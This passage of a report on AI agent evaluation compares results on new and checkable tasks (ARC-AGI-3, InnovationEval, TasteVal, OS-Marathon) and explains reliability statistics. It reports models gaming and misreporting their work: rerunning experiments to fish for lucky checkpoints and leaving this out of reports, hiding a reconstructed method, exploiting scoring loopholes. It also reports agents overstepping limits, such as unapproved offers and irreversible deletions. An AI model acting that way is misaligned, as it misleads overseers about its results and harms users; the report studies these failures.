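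The RLI's low rates are probably too pessimistic for the restructuring plan, because the plan consists of documents and spreadsheets, which models produce well. The cash forecast resembles the data analysis that models did well at Epoch, but choosing which plant to close resembles the research design that they did badly. A well-written plan could hide a poor choice of plant, as GPT-6 Astra's confident report hid its faulty experiment. The finance director would do better to spend her checking time on that choice than on the arithmetic.

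## Whether being new is what makes a task hard

The freelance animations and research reports that models did badly were all new pieces of work. Many were also hard to judge or needed software that the models couldn't use well, so the models' failures don't show how much newness alone contributed. One way to isolate the effect of newness is to change one detail of a familiar task and see whether the score drops. Another is to test models on new tasks without these complications, such as puzzles with exact rules.

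### Familiar tasks with one detail changed

The 2023 paper *Reasoning or Reciting?* tested language models on altered versions of tasks they did well. The models had to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, trace Python programs in which list positions are numbered from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings on a board where the knights and bishops had swapped places. The models, which included GPT-4, did much worse on the altered tasks. Separate questions showed that they usually understood the changed rule but often failed to apply it.

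*Embers of Autoregression* varied how common the right answer was. GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding works the same way in both cases. The paper's explanation is that a model trained to predict text leans towards common text.

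These experiments are good evidence that rarity alone can cause failure, because both versions of a task were about equally long and equally easy to check, and the prompt contained everything the model needed. But later models narrowed the gap. In 2024 the second group repeated its tests on o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, and found the largest gains on rare variants of common tasks, though o1 still did better when the answer was a likely one. An agent that can run code can now get around the problem by writing a few lines of Python to add in base 9 or decode the cipher.

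### Games that nobody has played before

A stricter test of newness came out in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small video games that people can solve at first sight. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of the world would not help.

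The Foundation also checked that the games differed. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as their separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered a game only if at least two finished it.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a person:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

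A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and models that use fewer actions than people earn only a small bonus. In March the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A score that low means models barely got started. In a five-level game, a model that finished only the first level and took three times as many actions as a person would score about 0.7%.

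Scores on the standard setup rose quickly, from 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September to 70.3% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same setup, slightly above the 79% that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave in November. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100%, but on a different setup.

The two setups differ in what the model carries from one move to the next. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes in its visible reply. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls a "provider adapter", also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off. If a model presses a key, sees a blue bar grow and works out in its hidden reasoning that the key lengthens blue bars, it loses that discovery on the standard setup unless it also wrote it in its reply. It may then have to work it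 out again ten moves later.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the setups at six levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup and at least 96.7% on the adapted one. On the standard setup, it scored 35.2% with no hidden reasoning but only 17.5% with a little, probably because a model that reasons in its visible reply keeps everything it has worked out.

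OpenAI had found the same problem earlier and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the official setup because, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that setup discarded its reasoning after each action. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was kept.

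The games were equally new in both setups, so newness cannot explain the 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores. The gap comes from the missing memory. A comparable problem in paid work would be an agent forgetting, halfway through a restructuring plan, why it ruled out closing a plant.

### Whether the games are still new

The rise from 0.5% to 70% in eight months may have happened because models became better at unfamiliar problems or because the games became more familiar to them.

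The Foundation has reason to suspect the second, because it believes developers' training had already covered its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose. Those benchmarks consist of grid puzzles that code each colour as a number. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, its prompt didn't mention the benchmark or the code, yet the model's reasoning used the right number for each colour. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, until a private puzzle is new to the model only in its details.

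Only 25 of ARC-AGI-3's 135 games are public, and the private ones use mostly different mechanics. But developers have known the format since March and could build similar games to train on, so by November a private game may have been new to the model without being a new kind of game.

The Foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds for three of the public games and then tried the scaffolds on the rest. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. The strategies the researchers had built into the scaffold worked where the game resembled the games they had seen.

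A model's score on the older puzzles is also a poor guide to how well it plays the games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% and 7.78%. Both benchmarks consist of puzzles new to the model, but ARC-AGI-2 had been public for more than a year and shows solved examples of each puzzle, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player has to work out the rules by experiment.

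Some teams got good results without training on the test games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that ran without internet access on a single graphics card. The agent tested guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition. It had some preparation, since it was designed for these benchmarks, but it learned each game's rules while playing.

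ARC-AGI-3 shows that current models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, often with fewer actions than people need. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. This counts against the view that models fail at jobs without close precedents. However, models seemed to learn little from experience on Epoch's board game, so the ARC-AGI-3 results may not generalise to other games.

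ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. A player can press a key, see at once what happens, and try something else, but the finance director cannot restart the negotiation if the lenders refuse an offer.

### An open problem in geometry

Research problems are new in a stronger sense, because nobody knows the answer and so no training text can contain it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among n points in a plane, can lie exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with one-unit sides give four such pairs. With grids of points, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better.

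More exactly, the conjecture was that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model disproved it by finding a fixed ε and arrangements of ever more points that exceed this limit. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

They could do this because Erdős's question is exact. Everyone agrees on what a unit distance is and what a counterexample must do. A reader can check each step of the proof without knowing how the model found it, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's unwritten wishes, as a restructuring plan would depend on the founder's.

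The disproof shows that newness alone doesn't make a task impossible for a model. It is weaker evidence of how often models succeed on new problems, because lists of solved problems leave out failed attempts. It also doesn't show that the model needed new methods, since a proof can answer an open question by combining known ones.

The same model can succeed on one new task and fail on another that looks easier, and newness does not explain the difference. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, before it scored 7.8% on puzzle games that members of the public can finish. Mathematical literature is a large part of what models learn from, and a proof can be checked, whereas the games came without instructions and the official setup gave the model no lasting memory.

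Faisal reports a similar judgment from the ARC Prize team, which thinks AI can work through open problems exhaustively once somebody has formalised them. The team pointed to recent proofs, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

### Two tests of AI research

Most research begins without an exact question. Two evaluations published in October 2026 measured how well models do AI research, and their main results support opposite conclusions.

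*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval. The researchers picked a recent paper, unseen by the tested models, that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) to invent a technique that beat a strong existing one, without internet access.

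Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared methods after similar amounts of training time, Sol's achieved 15% of that gain, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested "experimental taste", or skill at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Their eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The tested model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports back, and the cycle repeats until the computing budget runs out. The main measure is

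compute multiplier = computing the expert needs to reach a score / computing the model needs to reach it

If an expert reaches a score after 40 GPU-hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, which corresponds to reaching an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours, but the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with the best expert attempt on that task. Opus 5.5 was therefore more efficient than the best of a few specialists on each problem, which is a weaker result than beating the best of 24. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, and an expert run cost $9,123.

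| | InnovationEval | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Invent a new training technique | Get the best score on each of eight problems, by new or known means |
| Computing per attempt | 3,000 GPU-hours | 40 GPU-hours |
| Who writes the code | The tested model | A separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Human comparison | One published technique that worked | The best expert attempt under the same conditions |
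| Best result | 15% of the human technique's gain | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency |

The tests differ in too many ways to single out newness as the reason for the gap. Both sets of problems were new to the models, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept only tasks with no solution online. But TasteVal does not require a new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by originality. Some followed a known recipe, others combined known parts or changed one of them, and none contained a part that was missing from the literature. The experts' solutions didn't either, and 72% of them combined known parts.

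Other evidence suggests that AI agents seldom invent anything. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions to AI research problems and, after manual review, counted three as novel. Agents that departed from standard techniques were more likely to have found a loophole in the scoring than a new approach that worked. But a job can be new without requiring invention. Most bespoke work is probably like this, including restructuring plans, which seldom need a new form of debt.

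The human comparisons also differ. TasteVal's experts worked under the same budget as the models, and the results include their less successful attempts. InnovationEval compares two models with one technique that Epoch chose after it had succeeded. Many human teams also use thousands of GPU-hours on ideas that fail, and they rarely publish the results. The 15% shows that the models did not match a good published discovery, but a fair estimate of the gap between AI and researchers would include researchers who failed at the same assignment.

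### What happened when the answer was known

Epoch's follow-up runs come closer to isolating the effect of newness. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Owen and Bye expected them to find the task easier. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO, but did not say so in its report. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, the researchers gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these runs matched the original result.

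Knowing the answer helped Astra, but carrying out the known idea remained difficult, which suggests that newness was not the whole obstacle. Owen and Bye draw the same conclusion. The task was new to Epoch's agents in the sense that in every run they had to build this method in this codebase for the first time, but the same is true of a competent engineer who implements a published paper.

Part of the difficulty was telling a real improvement from luck. Training results vary from run to run, so a useless method will sometimes look good. Both of the original models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own.

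TasteVal shows a milder form of the same weakness. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. This mattered less in TasteVal because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the scoring to have little noise, and because each model saw only its score on practice data and was graded on hidden data. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions, which they credit partly to their careful prompts and task design.

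The researchers also varied how easy it was to check progress. In the normal version of TasteVal, a model can get its practice score in minutes. In a "messy" version of four tasks, they hid the scoring method and the practice data, so the model had to build its own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. The problems were as new as before, but losing a reliable score roughly halved the models' efficiency. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with the experts is unfair to the models, because the experts had the score available.

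*EurekaBench* (2026) found a comparable split when agents ran experiments to discover the mechanism behind a set of observations. The strongest agents came close to human scientists or passed them on predictive accuracy, which a program can score, but fell well short on scientific insight, meaning what their explanations revealed or suggested for later research. Because both scores come from the same problems, newness can't explain the difference.

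### Repetitive work that agents fail to finish

If newness were the main obstacle, repetitive work should be easy. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 office tasks that involve doing nearly the same thing many times, such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense report or marking a class's exam papers. Each task takes a person about 50 to 200 steps, and a program or a person can compare the result with the correct one.

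The best agent was GPT-5.4 using its own computer-use tools. It filled in 68% of individual fields correctly and completed 51% of the repeated units, such as a single receipt, but it finished only 11.5% of whole tasks, compared with 82.6% for people. Combined requirements lower the success rate here too. If each of five receipts had an independent 51% chance of being right, all five would be right less than 4% of the time.

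Some of the agents' mistakes were the kind people make in routine office work. In an insurance task with five supporting files, GPT-5.4 entered two and moved on to the final email. It put the subject line in the recipient field, attached nothing and never pressed send. Other agents took a message confirming one invoice to mean that the whole job was done. Unlike on the freelance projects, agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.4 finished 16.2% of the tasks that take people up to 100 steps and 6.8% of the longer ones.

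Wu and colleagues tried having a coordinating agent hand each receipt in turn to a fresh agent. With a weaker agent built on GPT-5, this lowered the share of units completed from 25% to 16%. In one run, an agent wrongly deleted receipts that were already uploaded and couldn't restore them. The next agent started from the damaged form, had no information about the error and made the damage worse.

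One demonstration raised the share of units completed from 25% to 41%. A person did part of the job once, and the researchers stored the recording as a map of steps that the agent could look up as it worked. This result complicates the meaning of "repetitive", because every organisation has its own expense form. Filling in the form was routine for the organisation but new to the agent, much like the manufacturer's account for pallet returns.

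Newness therefore caused some of the failures even in OS-Marathon, but it can't explain why an agent that has entered two files correctly stops before the third. That failure comes from the length of the job and from errors that carry over. The manufacturer's invoice system avoids most of these problems because each invoice is a separate record, so a mistake on one doesn't affect the next. GPT-5.4 was among the leading models in March 2026, so current agents probably finish more of these tasks.

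### Newness and checkability side by side

The table sorts these results, and a few from earlier, by whether the task was of a familiar kind and whether its result was easy to check.

| | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Repetitive office tasks in Wu and colleagues: 11.5% finished, against 82.6% for people. Epoch's basic chart: usually acceptable at the first attempt | The MIT study's text tasks: 60% of answers usable without edits. Epoch's recurring research reports: below its standard for employees |
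| **New** | ARC-AGI-3 games: 100% with full memory, 70% on the standard setup. Erdős's problem: solved. Jaffe and Sherburn: 2.3 times the expert's efficiency | InnovationEval: 15% of the human technique's gain. *EurekaBench*: scientific insight well below that of human scientists |

The new tasks in the bottom row don't have worse results than the familiar ones in the top row, as they would if newness were what made tasks hard. The best results in the table are on new tasks where somebody could check the work. Whether the work could be checked separates good results from bad ones, but only among new tasks. Among familiar tasks, agents did badly on long, checkable office work and fairly well on short open-ended texts.

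The entries come from different models and use different units, so nobody can calculate an effect from them. Some entries could also be placed differently. InnovationEval has a numerical score, which would put it partly in the left-hand column, although researchers had to work out that much of the apparent improvement was luck. The cell for new, checkable tasks contains the problems that laboratories are most eager to attempt and publicise, so it may make AI look better than it is.

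### The missing experiment

To settle whether being new is what makes a task hard, researchers would have to make tasks rarer while keeping everything else the same. The 2023 experiments did this for small puzzles, and the same method would work for paid tasks.

Suppose the researchers start with a common office job, such as coding 50 invoices under a firm's ledger rules. They write a second version with the same number of invoices and equally long rules, but take the rules from an industry with few firms. In a third version they invent the rules, for example by assigning freight charges according to the weight of the heaviest pallet. Each version includes all its rules, so none provides more context than the others, and the same kind of program checks all three.

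The design needs the following controls.

1. Accountants do all three versions. Their times show whether the jobs are equally long, and their errors show whether the unusual rules are harder for people too.
2. An accountant from outside the firm completes each job from the folder alone, which confirms that no unwritten fact is missing.
3. Every model gets the same tools, memory and time in each version, because ARC-AGI-3 showed that a change of memory alone can move a score by 30 points.
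4. The researchers keep the tasks private and invent new rules for each round, so that developers can't train on them.

The effect of rarity is the drop in the model's success rate minus the drop in people's. If a model falls from 85% on common rules to 70% on invented ones, while accountants fall from 90% to 84%, the model loses 15 points and the accountants lose 6, so the effect of rarity is 9 points.

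To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, researchers need about 290 tasks of each kind, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. Matching each rare task with a similar common one would reduce the number somewhat. Timing a person once on each of three versions of 290 tasks, at two hours each, would take 1,740 hours of professional work, which is expensive but well within what benchmark builders already spend.

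The researchers should repeat the experiment with an open-ended job, such as a letter asking lenders for more time, and have professionals judge the results without knowing who wrote them or which version they came from. They could then compare the extra drop from rarity in checkable and open-ended work. People who expect competence to carry over should predict a small drop in both, while those who doubt it should predict a large drop in both, even with full context. Those who think checking matters most should predict that the open-ended letters do worse overall and rare rules make little further difference.

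Comparing frequent and rare tasks in the MIT group's existing data would take less work, but naturally rare tasks may differ from common ones in many ways that the data don't record. In this experiment, the researchers decide which version is rare.

That control limits what the experiment can show. In real firms, rare jobs usually come with poorer records and fewer people who can judge the result, and the experiment deliberately removes both problems. A small drop in performance would show that unfamiliar rules do little harm by themselves, but not that a system will do well on the restructuring plan, where nobody has put the founder's wishes in the folder.

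## What a success rate says about the next task

Until researchers run such an experiment, a firm that wants to know whether an AI system will do a job well must rely mostly on the system's track record. The firm can use simple statistics to predict the next result from that record, but only under assumptions that tend not to hold for one-off work.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the manufacturer's system codes 300 invoices in a row and the clerk finds no mistakes. The system may still make mistakes occasionally. If it got 1 invoice in 100 wrong, it would have about a 5% chance of coding all 300 correctly (0.99^300). If it got 2 in 100 wrong, the chance would be about 0.2%. A failure rate much above 1% would be unlikely to produce this record, and statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound.

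For any number of clean runs, n, the bound is the failure rate f that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The formula is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong. The paper takes the rule from a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

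| Clean runs in a row | The failure rate could still be as high as | Time to collect them for invoices, at 40 a day | Time to collect them for a monthly task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2 hours | 10 months |
| 30 | 10% | Under a day | 2.5 years |
| 300 | 1% | 8 working days | 25 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 weeks | 250 years |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound. When a sample does contain failures, similar reasoning gives a range. The clerk's sample of 400 invoices had 12 mistakes, so her best estimate is 3%, and the true rate probably lies between about 2% and 5%.

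After one success and no failures, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate is still 95%, so a restructuring plan that worked at another company is almost no evidence by itself that the next one will work. A human adviser's first success is equally weak evidence, which is why clients also ask about training and similar cases. People who expect competence to carry over would also count the AI system's record on similar jobs, but then the buyer has to decide which jobs are similar.

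### When the next job is of another kind

The rule of three assumes that the checks catch every failure, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and that the next task comes from the same population as the recorded ones. The last assumption causes the most trouble for one-off work.

Suppose 95% of the jobs a system receives are familiar and it succeeds on 98% of them. The other 5% are unfamiliar, and it succeeds on half. Its record will show

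0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 50% = 95.6%

The 95.6% is correct for a job picked at random. A buyer with an unfamiliar job has only a 50% chance of success, and can't learn this from a longer record, which would only give a more precise estimate of the 95.6%. In 10,000 jobs, the system fails on 190 of the 9,500 familiar ones and 250 of the 500 unfamiliar ones, so unfamiliar jobs are 5% of the work but more than half of the failures.

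Anyone who can tell the two kinds of job apart can find the 50% failure rate on unfamiliar ones by counting each kind separately, but this takes a large sample. A sample of 400 jobs would contain about 20 unfamiliar ones, and if 10 of those failed, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The overall success rate also depends on the mix of jobs. If the firm is impressed by the record and sends the system more unusual work, so that 30% of its jobs are unfamiliar, the overall rate drops to 83.6%, although the system is no worse at either kind.

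*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measured how much a change of conditions can matter by testing 16 models on clean tasks and on versions of the same tasks with hazards added to the agent's surroundings. The success rate of the five models that did best on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3% on the hazardous ones. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the clean tasks but first on the hazardous ones. Extra attempts did not make up the loss. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous ones even when the best of four attempts counted.

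The hazards were chosen to cause trouble, so a typical one-off job probably wouldn't halve an agent's success rate. But a buyer who had only the clean scores would have overestimated every model and picked the wrong one.

### Two agents that both average 80%

An average success rate doesn't show how an agent's failures are spread across tasks. If two agents each score 80% on 100 tasks, the first might always solve the same 80 and fail the other 20, while the second has an 80% chance of solving any task each time it tries.

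Outcome consistency measures the difference. Testers run every task several times, work out the share of runs that succeed, p, and then average this quantity over all the tasks:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if it always succeeds (p = 1) or always fails (p = 0), and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent therefore has a consistency of 1, and the erratic agent has a consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

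Researchers also count the tasks an agent solves at least once in k tries (pass@k) and those it solves in all k tries (pass^k).

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Solved at least once in five tries | 80% | 99.97% |
| Solved five times out of five | 80% | 33% |

The steady agent is better for repeated work. Once the firm has found the 20 tasks it fails, it can give those to a person and leave the rest to the agent. The erratic agent is better when somebody can easily check the result, because the client can run it until an attempt passes.

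The choice between the two agents matters less for a job that comes up once and is hard to check. The steady agent's advantage is that people can know where it fails, but they learn that from earlier attempts at the same task. The finance director has no earlier attempts to learn from, so unless she knows whether restructuring is among the steady agent's weak spots, both agents give her an 80% chance of a sound plan.

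Agents with similar average success rates can differ in how consistently they succeed on the same task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each of its expert-written engineering tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on slightly more of its runs than GPT-6 Astra (26.6% against 23.4%). But Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, against 9 for Opus, while Opus earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for Astra. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* concludes that Opus suits users who can sample several attempts and verify them, while Astra suits users who need a single attempt to be right.

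The same test shows why a stable benchmark score isn't evidence that an agent is consistent. Of all the models, Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score from run to run but the most variable results on individual tasks. Its overall score stayed steady because good and bad luck on different tasks cancelled out. A firm that runs thousands of jobs benefits from this averaging, unlike a client with only one job.

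### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from average success, in a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks.

τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and changes them under written rules about refunds and fees, and it passes if the database ends in the correct state. GAIA consists of questions that take web browsing, reading files and running code to answer. Rabanser and colleagues call GAIA open-ended because an agent can go about the search in many ways. Each question has one short correct answer, though, so both benchmarks consist of checkable tasks.

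They measured four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same | Five identical runs of each task |
| Robustness | Whether small changes cause failures | Five rewordings of each instruction, tools that failed on a fifth of calls, and changed data formats |
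| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | Whether failures break rules or cause serious harm | An AI judge looked for violations, such as refunding the wrong amount |

Overall reliability is the average of the first three. Safety stays separate because an average would hide a rare disaster.

Accuracy, the share of tasks solved, rose steeply over the two years, but reliability rose much less, moderately on τ-bench and slightly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents can behave consistently more easily on τ-bench because a customer's request leads to few possible actions. On GAIA, a small misreading of the question can send the agent on an entirely different search. They note that differences in difficulty may also explain part of the gap. If they are right about structure, a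 one-off project should be even harder to do consistently, because it leaves the agent more choices than a GAIA question does.

The group publishes its scores online in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. For three of the models, the GAIA results are in Princeton's *Benchmark*, and the customer-service results are in *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. All the measures except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

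| Model and release date | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
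| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 answered almost twice as many questions as GPT-5.2 but was hardly more consistent. Claude 3 Haiku was more consistent than either because it nearly always failed, and repeated failure counts as consistency.

The study's main finding is weaker than it first appears, because even a poor agent starts with a high reliability score. Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them. The least accurate of the 15 agents solved 16.7% of tasks and still has an overall reliability of 0.69, while the top score is 0.87. Robustness also has little room to improve, since most of the models already recovered well from failing tools. Small gains in these scores can accompany a large change in how many tasks an agent solves every time, which is closer to what a firm automating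 a repeated job wants to know.

In the study's first version, a mistake in the formula gave a consistency score of zero to every task with mixed results. Readers pointed this out, and the corrected scores, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87. Scores based on five runs also overstate an erratic agent's consistency, because all five runs sometimes have the same result by luck. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would score about 0.49 on average, although its true consistency is 0.36.

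### Confidence that is right only on average

The agent's own estimate of success could be more useful than a track record for a one-off job, because the agent can take the details of the job into account. Such estimates can be judged on calibration and discrimination. An agent is calibrated if the jobs it rates at 80% succeed about 80% of the time. It discriminates if the jobs that succeed get higher ratings than the jobs that fail. The discrimination score is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher rating. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

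Calibration improved substantially in newer models. Discrimination on τ-bench also improved, but from a very low level. With most models, a user who accepted only the confident results would still have done little better than by picking at random. On GAIA, confidence was more useful to begin with, but discrimination did not improve, and it got worse in some recent models. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, discrimination fell from 0.80 to 0.76 while calibration rose from 0.81 to 0.88.

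Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 jobs right. The user has time to check 20, so she checks the ones with the lowest confidence.

| How well the agent's confidence discriminates | Failures she finds in the 20 she checks | Failures left in the 80 she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (0.5) | 4 | 16 |
| As well as GPT-5.5 on GAIA (0.76) | About 9 | About 11 |
| Perfectly (1) | 20 | 0 |

The middle row assumes that the ratings of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. The agent could be perfectly calibrated in all three cases. In the first row, it would only have to report 80% for every job.

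A fixed confidence threshold can let every failure through. If an agent reports 80% confidence on each of 100 jobs and fails 20 of them, a user who accepts any job rated 80% or higher will accept all 100, including the 20 failures, and check nothing. For the finance director, who has one job, the 80% rating only restates the agent's average success rate, because the agent would have given any job the same rating.

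Other studies find that models tend to be overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' estimates of their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews afterwards, even though the agent knew less. The difference was not always significant, but it raises a doubt about the Princeton results, since Rabanser and colleagues asked for confidence only after the work was done.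 Agents were best calibrated when asked to look for bugs in the work.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has an agent report its confidence from 0 to 100 with every action, and the number should match the chance that the whole task will succeed. The paper uses the final outcome as the target because several different actions can be right at any one step. Developers can score such predictions only on tasks whose outcome somebody eventually learns, so an agent could become good at predicting its failures on checkable work and remain poor at predicting them on restructuring plans.

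### Newer models

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a narrow range of real work and that they used only one scaffold for each. Their τ-bench results come from 26 tasks because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. They also had to block several ways agents could find the GAIA answers, including a file containing the answer and copies of the benchmark on the web. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026.

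Later tests that include newer models find that agents still often fail at tasks they can do. *CoworkerBench* (2026) gives agents everyday office work in a simulated organisation. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 68.2% of the tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks that it ran three times, it solved 84% at least once but only 50% every time. In half of the 32 tasks with mixed results, the agent did something it was not supposed to do in a failing run, such as making an advertiser an unapproved offer, which trying again can't undo.

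*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also found that of 24 tasks agents passed at least once, they passed only 12 every time. Results on most tasks barely varied between runs. This helps with repeated work, because a firm can rerun its common tasks to find the unstable ones.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times. GPT-5.2 solved 44 tasks on every run, 386 on only some runs, and 77 on none. The paper also estimates each model's chance of getting a task right 20 times in a row.

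| Model | Success on a single run | At least one success in 20 | Estimated chance of 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | – | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 93.9% | 17.6% |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, success on a single run rose by about a quarter, while the chance of 20 straight successes roughly quadrupled. Reliability improved faster than accuracy here, the opposite of the Princeton pattern, partly because the 20-out-of-20 measure doesn't count consistent failure as reliability. But newer or stronger models aren't always more reliable. Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model, could solve nearly every task at least once but few of them dependably. Astra ranked fifth on single runs but second on 20 out of 20, behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%.

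### Whether enough capability makes reliability moot

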